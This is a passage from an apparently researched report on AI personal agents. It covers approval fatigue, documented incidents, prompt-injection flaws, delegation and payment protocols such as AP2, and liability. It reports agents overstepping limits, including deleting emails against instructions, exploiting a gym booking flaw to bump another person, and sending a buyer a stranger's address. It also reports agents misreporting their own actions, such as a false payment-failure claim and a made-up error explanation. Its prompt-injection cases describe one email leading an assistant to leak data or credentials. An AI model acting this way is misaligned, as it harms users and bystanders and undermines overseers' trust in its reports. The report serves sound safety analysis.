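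| Purchases | The user approves | The user approves |
| The company's own warning | Defences reduce the risk but don't remove it | The agent "can and will still make mistakes" |

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes Custom Rules, which let users set preferences for what a dot may do. Users can also have the dot ask before it opens each new website. OpenAI offers an "Always allow" setting but doesn't recommend it.

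OpenAI bars ChatGPT from taking the most sensitive actions, even with the user's approval. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) quotes OpenAI's help pages as saying that users must do things "like changing a password or transferring money" themselves. This is inconvenient for people who want help with their banking, but if OpenAI enforces the rule outside the model, it is one of the stronger protections, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack.

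Approval is less strict for logins, because once the user approves one, the dot stays signed in until the session expires. Someone might approve access to a shop on Monday to check an order, and the dot could still be signed in on Thursday when it reads a hostile email. The main barrier would then be the request to approve a purchase, and other actions in the account might not require approval. Users can sign the dot out by clearing its cookies, and an Activity view shows what it has done.

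OpenAI says its defences against hidden instructions "help reduce the risk" but "do not eliminate it". Meta designs its agent on the assumption that an attacker may already have influenced it. The company pays security researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection against a single Muse user, and up to $300,000 for other reports. These rewards help Meta find weaknesses before criminals do, but they don't measure how many remain.

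### Approval as a habit

The user's approval is an important last defence against hostile instructions, but it works only if people read what they are approving. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta recommends human confirmation before irreversible actions, and that its Muse Wonder models should check with users before important ones.

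Research on older security warnings gives some reason to doubt that users will keep paying attention to an agent's approval requests. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people as they viewed computer warnings. The response in visual areas of the brain dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning. Warnings that changed in appearance held their attention better. An agent's approval requests usually look alike, and a busy user may see far more of them than security warnings.

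Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's account of auto mode. Most of those requests may deserve approval, so the figure doesn't show that users are careless. But someone who approves so many requests has little reason to expect the next one to be dangerous.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users become less likely to approve each action themselves as they gain experience. New users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

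Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong instead of checking each step in advance. That may be sensible for writing software, where the programmer can watch the work and often undo a mistake. It works less well for an agent that answers email overnight, because the agent has already sent the message by the time the user notices a problem.

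The study also suggests that agents could ask for approval less often by asking only before irreversible actions. In a sample of actions by agents that Anthropic's business customers had built, only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a user whose agent took 500 actions a week would have to approve about four. An email agent would need approval much more often, since sending messages is a large part of its job, but it could still file, search and draft without asking.

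The content of the request matters as well. "Send the itinerary to Ana?" gives the user little chance to notice a stranger's address. A better request would show the full address and say that it came from an email rather than from the user's contacts. The harness should fill in these details because hostile text might cause the model to describe the action misleadingly. CaMeL's labels contain the information needed for this.

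Microsoft reached a similar conclusion with an agent that helps keep its customers' cloud services running. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, explains that human review made the agent safer but less autonomous, while giving it permanent credentials made it more autonomous but less safe. As a compromise, Microsoft put the controls in the software around the model. For a personal agent, this could mean letting it send any message to people already on the calendar invitation and requiring approval for anyone else. The user would see fewer approval requests, and each would be more likely to need a careful look.

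## What has gone wrong in real use

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm with her before acting on her email. It began deleting messages anyway. Most published incidents with personal agents are similar. The agent made a mistake or went further than its user wanted, nobody was attacking it, and the user lost little or no money. Attacks on agents are known mainly from demonstrations by security researchers. These cases don't show how often such problems occur.

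### Mistakes with email and bank data

Yue's case is well documented because she described it herself. Her agent ran on a Mac mini and had permission to delete email. According to TechRadar's *OpenClaw should terrify anyone who thinks AI agents are ready*, hundreds of emails vanished. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that she admitted to overconfidence.

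Yue explained on X that the agent had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compress its record of the work, and her instruction to wait got lost. An approval step in the harness is therefore a stronger safeguard than an instruction in the model's record, because it would have blocked the deletions even after the model lost the instruction.

Shane Mac, a chief executive, had connected an agent named Grok Bot to his bank account. In October 2026 it exposed his bank balances and spending in his company's Slack. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) attributes the leak to several agents sharing one cloud computer. *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news roundup, attributes it to confusion over chat names.

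The two explanations require different fixes. If the agents shared a computer, the provider should separate their data. If the agent confused two chats, the harness should show the user where a message is going before posting it. Both explanations may be true, since an agent could pick up data from one job and post it during another. Neither account mentions stolen money, but Mac can't undo the disclosure to his colleagues.

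### Mistakes with purchases and bookings

| Agent | Access | What it did | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | A payment card | Booked the same two-night hotel stay twice | Nothing extra, because staff cancelled one booking worth $408 plus taxes and fees |
| Instinct | Flight and restaurant bookings | Cancelled a flight in the middle of a query and, in another case, ran up a restaurant no-show fee | $200 for the restaurant, and an unknown amount for the flight |
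| Not named | A shop account holding a refund | Ordered a swimsuit when the user wanted only to find one | The price of the swimsuit, unless she returned it |
| Not named | An online grocery cart | Added 72 eggs that weren't on the user's list | The price of the eggs |

In the hotel case, Meta's Muse agent reported that the payment had failed and the card hadn't been charged, but the payment had gone through and Muse had made two bookings. *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (Le Fil IA, 2026) summarises the case from a journalist's test for The Information. Le Fil IA's AI agents wrote the summary, and the site published it without a human reading it first, so the details are less certain than they would be in the original.

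Payment software has a standard protection against paying twice. If a program gets no confirmation that a payment worked, it resends the request with the same reference number, and the payment company recognises the number and charges the card only once. An agent that fills in a hotel's booking form a second time creates a new request with a new number, so this protection doesn't apply. The agent would have to check the account or the user's email for a confirmation before trying again.

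The evidence on Instinct, an agent from the start-up Sphere Street Technologies, is weaker. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) retells the incidents in a commentary on the company's value. It adds that Instinct has got some users banned from platforms, which could harm them more than a restaurant fee.

InternetUA also reports that a shopper who had returned a swimsuit asked an agent to help her find a replacement. The agent spent her refund on an order without the usual confirmation. The article credits another Ukrainian site and names neither the agent nor the shop, so the evidence is weak. The case could also count as overreach, because she had asked only for a suggestion. If the account is accurate, the failure matters beyond this one order, because consumer agents rely heavily on approval before each purchase.

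*AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Matt Smith, an investor, checked out a cart that his agent had filled, apparently without noticing four cartons of 18 eggs. The approval step worked, but the mistake still got through. Smith's screenshots are the only source. When he asked for an explanation, the agent suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of his list. Smith pointed out that the list had no such line, and the agent then said it had added the eggs without any reason. Its first explanation was also wrong, so users shouldn't treat an agent's account of an error as evidence of the cause.

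Meta's own staff have also reported problems in internal posts. According to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), they wrote that Muse got into encrypted personal messages, gave users made-up information about purchases and sent them chats that seemed to be meant for other people. These posts are better evidence than a stranger's screenshots because Meta's employees can see more than one user's account and have little reason to exaggerate. The misdirected chats are the most troubling problem because Muse's separate virtual machines should keep people's data apart. If the chats did belong to other users, those users could not have prevented the leak.

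### Agents that went further than the user asked

The clearest case of overreach happened at a gym in Melbourne. A member named Andrew asked his OpenClaw agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude, to book him into a popular morning class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed.

Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked the agent whether it was possible to move him to the top. He hadn't told it to do so, but the agent tried it out by removing the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third. When he told the agent to undo the change, it replied that it couldn't put the person back.

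Andrew told the story to Australia's ABC News, and Slashdot's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Website In First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack* and Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* quote long passages of its report. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government cyber security agency, published a notice about the case the next day, based on the ABC report (ASD, 2026). The notice shows that officials took the case seriously, but it doesn't independently confirm the facts.

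*He Just Wanted a Gym Reservation* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that Andrew had the agent draft a warning to the software's maker, which he checked and sent. The company told the ABC that it didn't discuss specific security matters, NDTV reports, so there is no public confirmation that it has fixed the flaw. Australian law is also unsettled on who would be responsible for what the agent did.

ASD advises people to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. That advice probably wouldn't have helped here, because booking a gym class is a very low-risk task. The danger came from what the agent could do while completing it. ASD also recommends that a person approve an agent's actions when they may affect other users, which fits this case much better.

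Muse gave a buyer the address of Matt Robb, a Toronto man, who found out only after the buyer had turned up outside his house late at night. Muse had also messaged the buyer "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, Grantham-Philips reports. Robb and the buyer made amends, and Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong.

Muse may have been using a permission that Robb had given, as Sood notes in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026). A seller normally has to give an address for a pickup, so a general permission to handle the sale might have covered sharing the address. But Muse had no basis for telling the buyer that Robb was there, which looks like a plain mistake.

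Overreach can also harm people who have never used an agent. Matplotlib, a widely used charting program, requires a human who understands each change to take part. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), one of its volunteer maintainers describes rejecting code from an agent called MJ Rathbun, which responded by publishing an article attacking his character. His account is good evidence of what the agent published, but weaker evidence that it acted on its own initiative, because at first nobody knew who was running it or what instructions it had. The operator later came forward.

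International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Accessing U.S. Bank Accounts Without Their Approval* (2026) reports that banks have detected agents that appeared to exceed their users' instructions. However, a bank often can't see what those instructions were.

### The model OpenAI withheld

Companies sometimes find this kind of behaviour before the public can use a model. On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

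Straying from the task and deception both matter a lot for personal agents. An agent that strays may do what Andrew's did at the gym. Deception makes this harder to catch, because many users check an agent's work mainly by reading its own report.

The day after the Reuters report, OpenAI announced dots, which runs on the earlier GPT-6 Astra. According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, Altman told the audience they could delegate ambitious work to it as they would to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff". People value initiative in a chief of staff, but it is hard to train an agent to take initiative without also getting some overreach.

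OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to users, so it harmed none of them. That decision shows that the company's tests can catch serious problems and that OpenAI will delay a product because of them, but it is less reassuring about problems the tests miss. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Flaws found by researchers and thefts from users

The best-known security flaw in an assistant with access to email is EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which could read a worker's email and company files. An attacker could have made Copilot leak information from those files by sending the worker one email, without the worker clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said the flaw had not affected any customers.

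EchoLeak didn't require Copilot to have permission to send email, so it is a practical example of Willison's warning that information can leave by other routes.

On October 1, 2026, researchers at Salt Security published a similar result for Manus, another agent that can connect to a user's accounts. They sent an email to their own test Gmail account, which was linked to Manus, and obtained the credentials for its Gmail and Google Drive, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Personal Agents* (2026). A thief with those credentials could have kept using the accounts without going through the agent again. No user lost anything, since the researchers tested only their own account. The newspaper doesn't mention a fix.

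The flaw in Muse's Mac app, which Meta has fixed, and the laboratory cases that Shapira and colleagues describe belong in the same group.

Thefts from real users are much harder to find. In February 2026 the security company Hudson Rock reported that malware had copied one person's OpenClaw files, including access tokens. The malware stole many kinds of files and didn't trick the agent, so the case is better evidence of the risk of keeping credentials on a home computer than of the risk of prompt injection.

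The shortage of known thefts is only mildly reassuring, because thieves benefit from hiding their methods, whereas researchers build their reputations by publishing flaws. If a criminal used an agent to get a password-reset email and then emptied a bank account, the bank would see a correct password and might record an ordinary account takeover. The victim might never connect the loss with an email the agent had read weeks earlier. Personal agents also had few users before Muse launched in September 2026, so criminals had little reason to target them.

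### Why the cases give no rate of harm

Calculating how often agents cause harm requires the number of harmful tasks and the total number of tasks. Agent providers don't appear to publish either. Meta's count of Muse users isn't a substitute for the total number of tasks, because a user might give the agent one task a day or thirty.

Suppose Muse's roughly 2.5 million daily users each give it one task a day, which makes 75 million tasks in 30 days, and that 20 harmful cases reach the press in that time. The rate then depends almost entirely on how many cases never reach the press:

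| Share of harmful cases that the press reports | Harmful cases in the month | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 20 | 1 in 3.75 million tasks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 | 1 in 3,750 tasks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 million | About 1 in 38 tasks |

The same headlines could come from an extremely safe product or from one that goes wrong for most daily users within a couple of months, depending on what share of failures gets reported. That share is unknown but surely far below 100%. Someone whose agent orders the wrong yogurt is unlikely to tell a journalist, or even the agent's provider. Some users also won't notice that their agent missed a cheaper flight or left a guest off an invitation.

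Striking stories, by contrast, can be overcounted. The removal of one person from a gym's waiting list led to articles in several countries and a government notice, and PBS later used it as an example when explaining how agents come to hack into systems. A count of articles would include that case many times. Some of the people who report problems also aren't typical users. Robb, who reviews consumer technology for a living, told Grantham-Philips that he had approached Muse as a "guinea pig".

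Incident databases mostly collect such articles, so they share these gaps. The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, runs an incident monitor with an entry called *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026). An AI system wrote the entry's summary, which the OECD says shouldn't be taken as its official view. According to the summary, the agent cancelled the reservation to move its owner up the list, but the agent told Andrew that it had been testing what was possible. Databases like this are useful for learning what kinds of failure occur, but they don't record the tasks that went well.

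Insurers are better placed to measure how often incidents happen, because they know how many policies they have sold and how many claims they have paid. But the public figures so far are about the size of losses. Tiarsmith cites IBM's 2026 report on data breaches, which puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, and at about $6 million for incidents related to AI. These averages cover breaches that happened, mostly at companies, so they don't show how likely a breach is for one person with one agent. The insurer Chubb now covers some AI incidents but excludes those that would lead many customers to claim at once, as a flaw in a shared model might.

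UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reports card fraud as a share of total spending, in pence lost per £100. To calculate the same figure for agents, banks would need to know which payments were made by an agent, and many currently can't tell.

Payment companies may be able to do it sooner. Stripe and Forter already identify and count purchases by agents, so they could publish the share that ends in a refund or dispute and compare it with the share for people who shop for themselves. The comparison would have to allow for differences in what people and agents buy, since travel bookings probably go wrong more often than orders for socks. The comparison would also miss harm that doesn't involve a purchase, such as Yue's deleted emails and the gym member's lost place on the waiting list.

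## How authority can be granted, limited, proved and withdrawn

Banks can't count agents' mistakes while agents sign in with their customers' passwords, because a correct password shows only that somebody knew it. An account provider that wants to hold the right party responsible needs answers to four questions:

- Who is the user?
- Which agent is acting?
- What has the user allowed the agent to do?
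- Does this particular action fall within that permission?

A shared password merges all of these into one. The account provider takes the password as proof that the user is present, and because users may do anything in their own accounts, the provider has nothing further to check.

Aashis Luitel gives an example in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop has a record of the order from the user's account, the agent provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All these records may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the task. A limited token might not help. If the user approved a token weeks ago that permits checkout, the shop receives a valid token, but the instruction not to buy stays with the agent provider.

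The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts". NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* describes consumer agents as harder to deal with than workplace ones. An employer can give each agent its own identity, but a shop has little control over the agents its customers use and may not be able to tell them from people.

### Tokens for the user, the agent and the permission

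South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose separating the questions by extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. In OpenID Connect, an identity provider such as Google confirms to other websites who somebody is. Under the proposal, the user signs in with the identity provider, registers the agent there and then signs a permission for it. The agent ends up with three tokens to present:

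| Token | What it contains | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| User ID token | Information about the user, signed by the identity provider | Whose agent this is |
| Agent ID token | An identifier for the agent and, optionally, its abilities and known limitations | Which agent is acting |
| Delegation token | The permission, its limits and its expiry date, signed by the user | That this user gave this agent this permission |

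The delegation token also contains a hash of each of the other tokens. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and any change to the data changes the fingerprint. A thief therefore can't attach one agent's permission to another agent.

If the airline in the Chicago example accepted such tokens, it would see that the user had allowed this agent to change one booking and spend up to $150 by Thursday. If the agent tried to buy a membership in the travel club, the airline could refuse, because the permission covers only a flight change. In an ordinary signed-in session, the airline would treat the membership like any other sale.

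To answer the last of the four questions, the airline still has to compare each request with the permission. That is easy if the permission names a booking or a folder, but hard if it describes a task. A rule such as "don't reveal anything sensitive" means different things in different situations. South and colleagues therefore suggest that users write their wishes in ordinary language, have a language model translate them into formal rules, and check the rules before they take effect. For example, a user might give an agent access to the files for one project but not to any financial folders, and the model would list the folders by name. Ordinary software would then enforce the list, even if a hostile email later fooled the agent. The user's check matters because the model might overlook a budget stored among the project files.

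Since January 2020, an extension to OAuth has allowed a single token to name both the person who delegated a task and the program acting for them. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a post on a security blog, says that most agents still use the user's token. If a hostile web page tricks such an agent into exporting a customer list, the export appears in the log as an employee's action.

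### One purchase through Google's payment protocol

In September 2025, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for proving what a user authorised an agent to buy. AP2 uses mandates, which are signed records of that authorisation. The first version had three kinds of mandate, according to *Agents of Commerce*.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle it. Either can be open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, authorising one exact purchase.

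AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample records for a pair of gold trainers. With the user absent at the time of payment, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent turns the user's request into limits: one pair of these shoes, in this size, from this shop, for no more than $200, within an hour.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary software and not by a language model, shows the limits. The user confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs the open mandates. They include the agent's public key, so a program that copies them can't use them without the agent's matching private key.
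3. The user leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a description of it, including the $199 price and the terms for delivery and returns.
4. The agent signs closed mandates containing a hash of that signed basket. If anyone changes the price afterwards, the hash no longer matches.
5. The credential provider, the company that supplies the user's card details, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against the user's limits. It then issues a payment token for this purchase.
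6. The shop checks the basket against the items the user allowed, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that basket. Both return signed receipts.

The protocol gives each company only what it needs for its own check:

| Company | What it can verify | What it doesn't need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | The basket is the one it signed, and the user allowed these items from this shop | The user's spending limit |
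| Credential provider | The shop, the amount and the timing are within the user's limits | What is in the basket |
| Payment processor | The payment is for this basket | Why the user wanted it |

The $200 limit should be hidden from the shop, which might otherwise raise its price to match. A shop that processes its own payments might still see the limit.

The purchase is simpler if the user is present, because they see the final basket on the trusted surface and approve it directly, much as users of Muse and dots already do. A shop can also require this direct approval when the limits are too vague, for example because the user asked for a type of shoe instead of a specific one.

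These rules would have stopped some of the mistakes that agents have made. A $150 limit alone would let an agent buy the travel club membership, but AP2 requires the basket to match the user's list of items exactly, so the airline would reject a basket with the membership in it. AP2 also forbids an agent to reuse a mandate until it has a receipt showing that the last attempt failed. That rule would have applied when Muse booked the same hotel stay twice, but the agent itself has to follow it, and AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. *Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes a protocol of its own, cites work by Lan and colleagues that adds outside enforcement to ensure each authorisation works only once, even when several payments run at the same time.

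A more basic weakness is that the "user's" signature may not come from the user. AP2 lets companies accept either a credential that the user holds or a signature from an agent provider on a list of trusted providers. The sample records for the trainers use an agent provider's key. A signature made with that key shows the shop that the provider says the user agreed, which is weaker evidence if the dispute is between the user and the provider.

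### Visa, Mastercard, and OpenAI with Stripe

Other companies' schemes deal with different parts of the problem. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, mainly helps shops identify agents. The agent signs its requests to the shop's website, and the shop checks the signature. AP2 carries information about what the user authorised, as Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive* points out, so a shop could use both.

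Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025. Mastercard registers each agent before it can use the service and replaces the card number with a substitute number that works only for that agent. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe introduced that September, standardises the checkout. The agent sends the shop the order and a Stripe payment token that the shop can charge only for that order.

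| Scheme | Who vouches for the agent | Who holds the card details |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user, by signing the agent's key, or a trusted agent provider | The credential provider |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Not the protocol's main concern: often Visa and the user's bank, or a shop with a saved card |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Mastercard | Mastercard and the user's bank |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The agent provider, such as OpenAI, which identifies itself to each shop | Stripe or another payment company |

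All four can keep the card number away from the language model. They differ more in who gains influence. The card companies decide which agents count as trusted in their own schemes, while OpenAI and Stripe's protocol lets each shop choose which agent providers to deal with.

So far, agents place most of their orders through shops' ordinary pages rather than the special checkouts, and the shop usually receives no mandate with these orders. Visa's signatures can accompany requests for ordinary pages, so a shop could use them to identify the agent, but not to find out what the user has allowed it to buy.

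### What a valid record can't settle

A complete set of AP2 records can show what the user saw and signed, but not that the user understood it. Matt Smith checked out a cart with 72 eggs he didn't want. If the purchase had used AP2, he would probably have signed for the eggs, and his signature would have become evidence that he wanted them.

The agent can also make mistakes when it translates a request into limits. If a user asks for "the trainers Ana has" and the agent writes down the wrong model, every later check will pass. Luitel wants the agent provider to keep the original request next to the structured version so that investigators can find this kind of error, though they would still have to decide what the user meant.

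The records also contain nothing about the shops the agent ignored. It might have paid $199 for shoes that another shop sold for $150, because it searched badly or the seller paid the agent's provider a commission. Both mandates would still be valid. A hostile web page could likewise steer the agent to an overpriced shop, provided the user's limits allowed that shop and price.

Mandates would help most in cases like the shirt purchase, which the user never authorised. A shop that required a mandate would reject the order because the agent had none. But most shops accept a saved card through their ordinary checkout, where the order would still go through.

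### Spending limits and expiry

AP2 lets users limit each payment and, for repeat purchases, the total. Users need both limits. For example, an agent allowed to spend up to $100 on groceries every week could spend $5,200 in a year unless the user also sets a total budget of, say, $1,000.

A limit on total spending is harder to enforce than a limit on one payment, because the system has to track earlier payments. Suppose $100 of the budget remains and the agent starts two $60 orders at the same moment. If both orders are checked against the balance before either payment is deducted, both will pass and the user will be $20 over budget. *Provable Authority* suggests reserving the money before approving a payment. The first order would then reserve $60, and the second would fail because only $40 was left.

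Expiry dates limit the damage from a stolen or forgotten permission. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task. An hour is enough to buy a particular shoe, but a user who wants to buy it when the price falls below $100 may need a permission that lasts for months.

If a permission has to last, the account provider can at least tie it to the agent's private key. NIST warns that anyone who obtains an ordinary access token can use it, and that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. The malware that copied one OpenClaw user's files in February took tokens of this kind. A thief who copied a permission tied to a key would also need the key to use it, although malware on the same computer might find the key too.

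### Withdrawing permission and keeping logs

Revocation lets a user withdraw a permission before it expires. In South and colleagues' design, the delegation token can include an address where a shop or bank can check whether the permission is still valid. The token's signature stays mathematically valid after the user revokes the permission, so a shop that checks only the signature will keep accepting the token until it expires. If the shop checks the permission once an hour, an agent could keep buying for up to an hour after the user revokes it.

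An agent may also change while its permission stays the same, for example when its provider replaces the model. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), an industry paper, proposes short-lived identities tied to the agent's current code and model, with a fresh check at each critical operation that an altered agent would fail. For a personal agent, this could mean asking users to renew their permissions after every update, and people who see that request often will probably stop reading it.

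Logs are useful after a mistake only if they identify both the user and the agent, and if someone can link the logs together. According to the World Economic Forum, responsibility can become diffuse because many parties are involved, including the model's maker, the developers of add-ons and the user. Luitel wants every company's records to identify the user, the agent and the task in the same way, and to show whether anyone has altered them later.

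The AI AGENT Act would require part of this. Luitel writes that Senator Warner introduced the bill on July 21, 2026, but some accounts still called it a draft in August. It would generally require agents that act for users to keep records in real time, and it would direct NIST to find or develop standards for verifying delegation. It wouldn't expressly require the records of the shop, the agent provider and the payment service to fit together, which would be needed in the shirt case.

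### Agents that hire other agents

Personal agents may soon pass work to specialist agents. Suppose the user's agent, which is allowed to spend $150 on changing a flight, hires a travel company's agent to do it. The airline receives the request from an agent the user has never dealt with. To check the request, the airline needs a chain of signed permissions, from the user to the first agent and from the first agent to the second.

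Each link should grant no more authority than the one before it. The first agent could pass on the power to change this booking for up to $90, but not the power to spend $300 or read the user's email. If the user cancels the first agent's permission, the second agent's should stop working too, so the airline would have to check every link. The chain also needs a length limit, or at least a rule on whether an agent may delegate to other agents. Luitel's structured version of the shirt task forbids the agent to pass on its authority to buy.

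There is no settled way yet to delegate authority through a chain of agents. The login-software company WorkOS says current OAuth can handle one person delegating to one agent, but NIST treats longer chains as an open question. AP2's designers think their mandates could support such chains, but the current version doesn't include this. Transaction Tokens, a draft standard that NIST mentions, would carry the details of a permission from one system to the next and narrow the permission along the way.

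### Standards that are still being written

NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry-led standards that let people trust agents and let agents work with each other. The same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's questions about how to identify agents and how to issue and revoke their keys. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. In March, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, responded to a separate NIST request for information, saying that both people and agents expect more detailed control than today's identity systems provide.

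In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the guidelines are for federal agencies and cloud providers and cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. A company that runs personal agents could follow the same advice.

Work on agents themselves is at an earlier stage. In late October, NIST was still publishing principles, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Google has handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, where two working groups will continue to develop it. In August, NIST described FIDO's work on tying agents to users' identities as "still in early phases". Forkast's *What Is Agent Identity* found that no organisation had ratified a single standard for agent identity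 by mid-2026.

NIST's project also concentrates on businesses, which can require their staff to use a secure system. Consumers will keep handing over passwords if that is easier, so NIST thinks the secure method also has to be easy. For users of Muse or dots, that probably means a single approval screen that works at every shop, which no company can provide alone.

### Privacy and the power to certify

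Better records make it easier to hold someone responsible, but they also make people easier to track. Suppose an agent contacts a pharmacy, a divorce lawyer and a recruiter in the same week, and each asks the same identity provider whether the agent's tokens are valid. The provider now knows about all three contacts. Frequent checks for revoked permissions make this worse, because each check reveals another visit.

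South and colleagues describe an alternative, verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that the user or agent holds and can show in part. A restaurant might learn that an agent may book a table for somebody, without learning the person's full name or what else the agent may do. The restaurant can check the signature without contacting the identity provider each time. But revocation is harder to organise without a central service, and OpenID Connect already has well-tested software for it. South and colleagues expect a mixture of verifiable credentials and OpenID Connect to work best in practice.

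Accountability doesn't always require the shop to know who the user is. The agent provider could give each shop a different identifier for the same user's agent, keep the link to the real person, and disclose it only in a dispute. Shops then couldn't combine their records to track the user. The user would have to trust the agent provider, which in most cases already knows far more about them than any shop does.

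Whoever certifies agents would also gain power over the market. If shops accept only agents on a trusted list, the company that keeps the list decides which agents can do business. Google wrote AP2 and has its own shopping agents, so moving the protocol to FIDO reduces a conflict of interest. But FIDO's members include Google, Amazon, Meta, Visa and Mastercard, which have much more influence there than a small developer does.

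People who run OpenClaw at home would have the most trouble with such a list, because there may be no agent provider to put on it. AP2's other option, a credential that the user holds, would let them take part if shops accepted it, but some might refuse because nobody had vetted the software.

A website can also turn an agent away because it identifies itself, as Amazon probably would have done if Perplexity had agreed to label its Assistant. Reliable identification would remove one of the banks' reasons for refusing outside agents, but it would also help a bank admit its own agent and keep out a rival's.

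## Who bears the loss when an agent pays or acts wrongly

When an agent makes a wrong payment in the United States, the user usually bears the loss, even if the bank knows which agent made it. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter calls this "the new refund trap". He says that once a customer has authorised an AI to act, banks treat the result as the customer's responsibility. Painter has a commercial interest in the issue because he runs Nametag, which sells identity checks, but American law mostly supports him when the agent made a mistake. The law is much less clear when an attacker caused the payment.

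### Contracts made by software

American agency law requires two persons, one who asks and one who agrees to act. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of court-made law, therefore treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

If a human assistant who may spend $150 orders something for $900, the shop can hold the employer to the deal only if the employer authorised it or led the shop to think it was authorised. Otherwise, the shop can claim its loss from the assistant. If the assistant is a program, the shop can't claim anything from it, so either the user pays or the shop has to look for another company to hold liable. Businesses can't avoid liability by blaming their software either. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot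 was responsible.

Programs can form contracts for people. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Section 14 lets two such programs make a valid contract even if no human knew about it or read the terms. According to the official comments, programs might one day learn from experience, and it would then be up to courts to adapt the definition to them.

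Section 14 allows such contracts, but one binds the user only if it counts as the user's act. That is easy to show for a flight the user asked for and harder to show for a purchase triggered by a stranger's email.

Under Section 10, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a shop's program can cancel the order if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. They must tell the shop promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. For example, someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page could use this rule.

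A user whose agent made the mistake would have more trouble. Section 10 covers errors by an "individual", meaning a human being, and most checkouts show a final page where the buyer can correct the order. If the agent clicked through that page while the user was asleep, it is unsettled whether the user had a chance to correct the order. If section 10 doesn't apply, the ordinary law of mistake does, and it mainly helps buyers when the seller knew or should have known that something was wrong.

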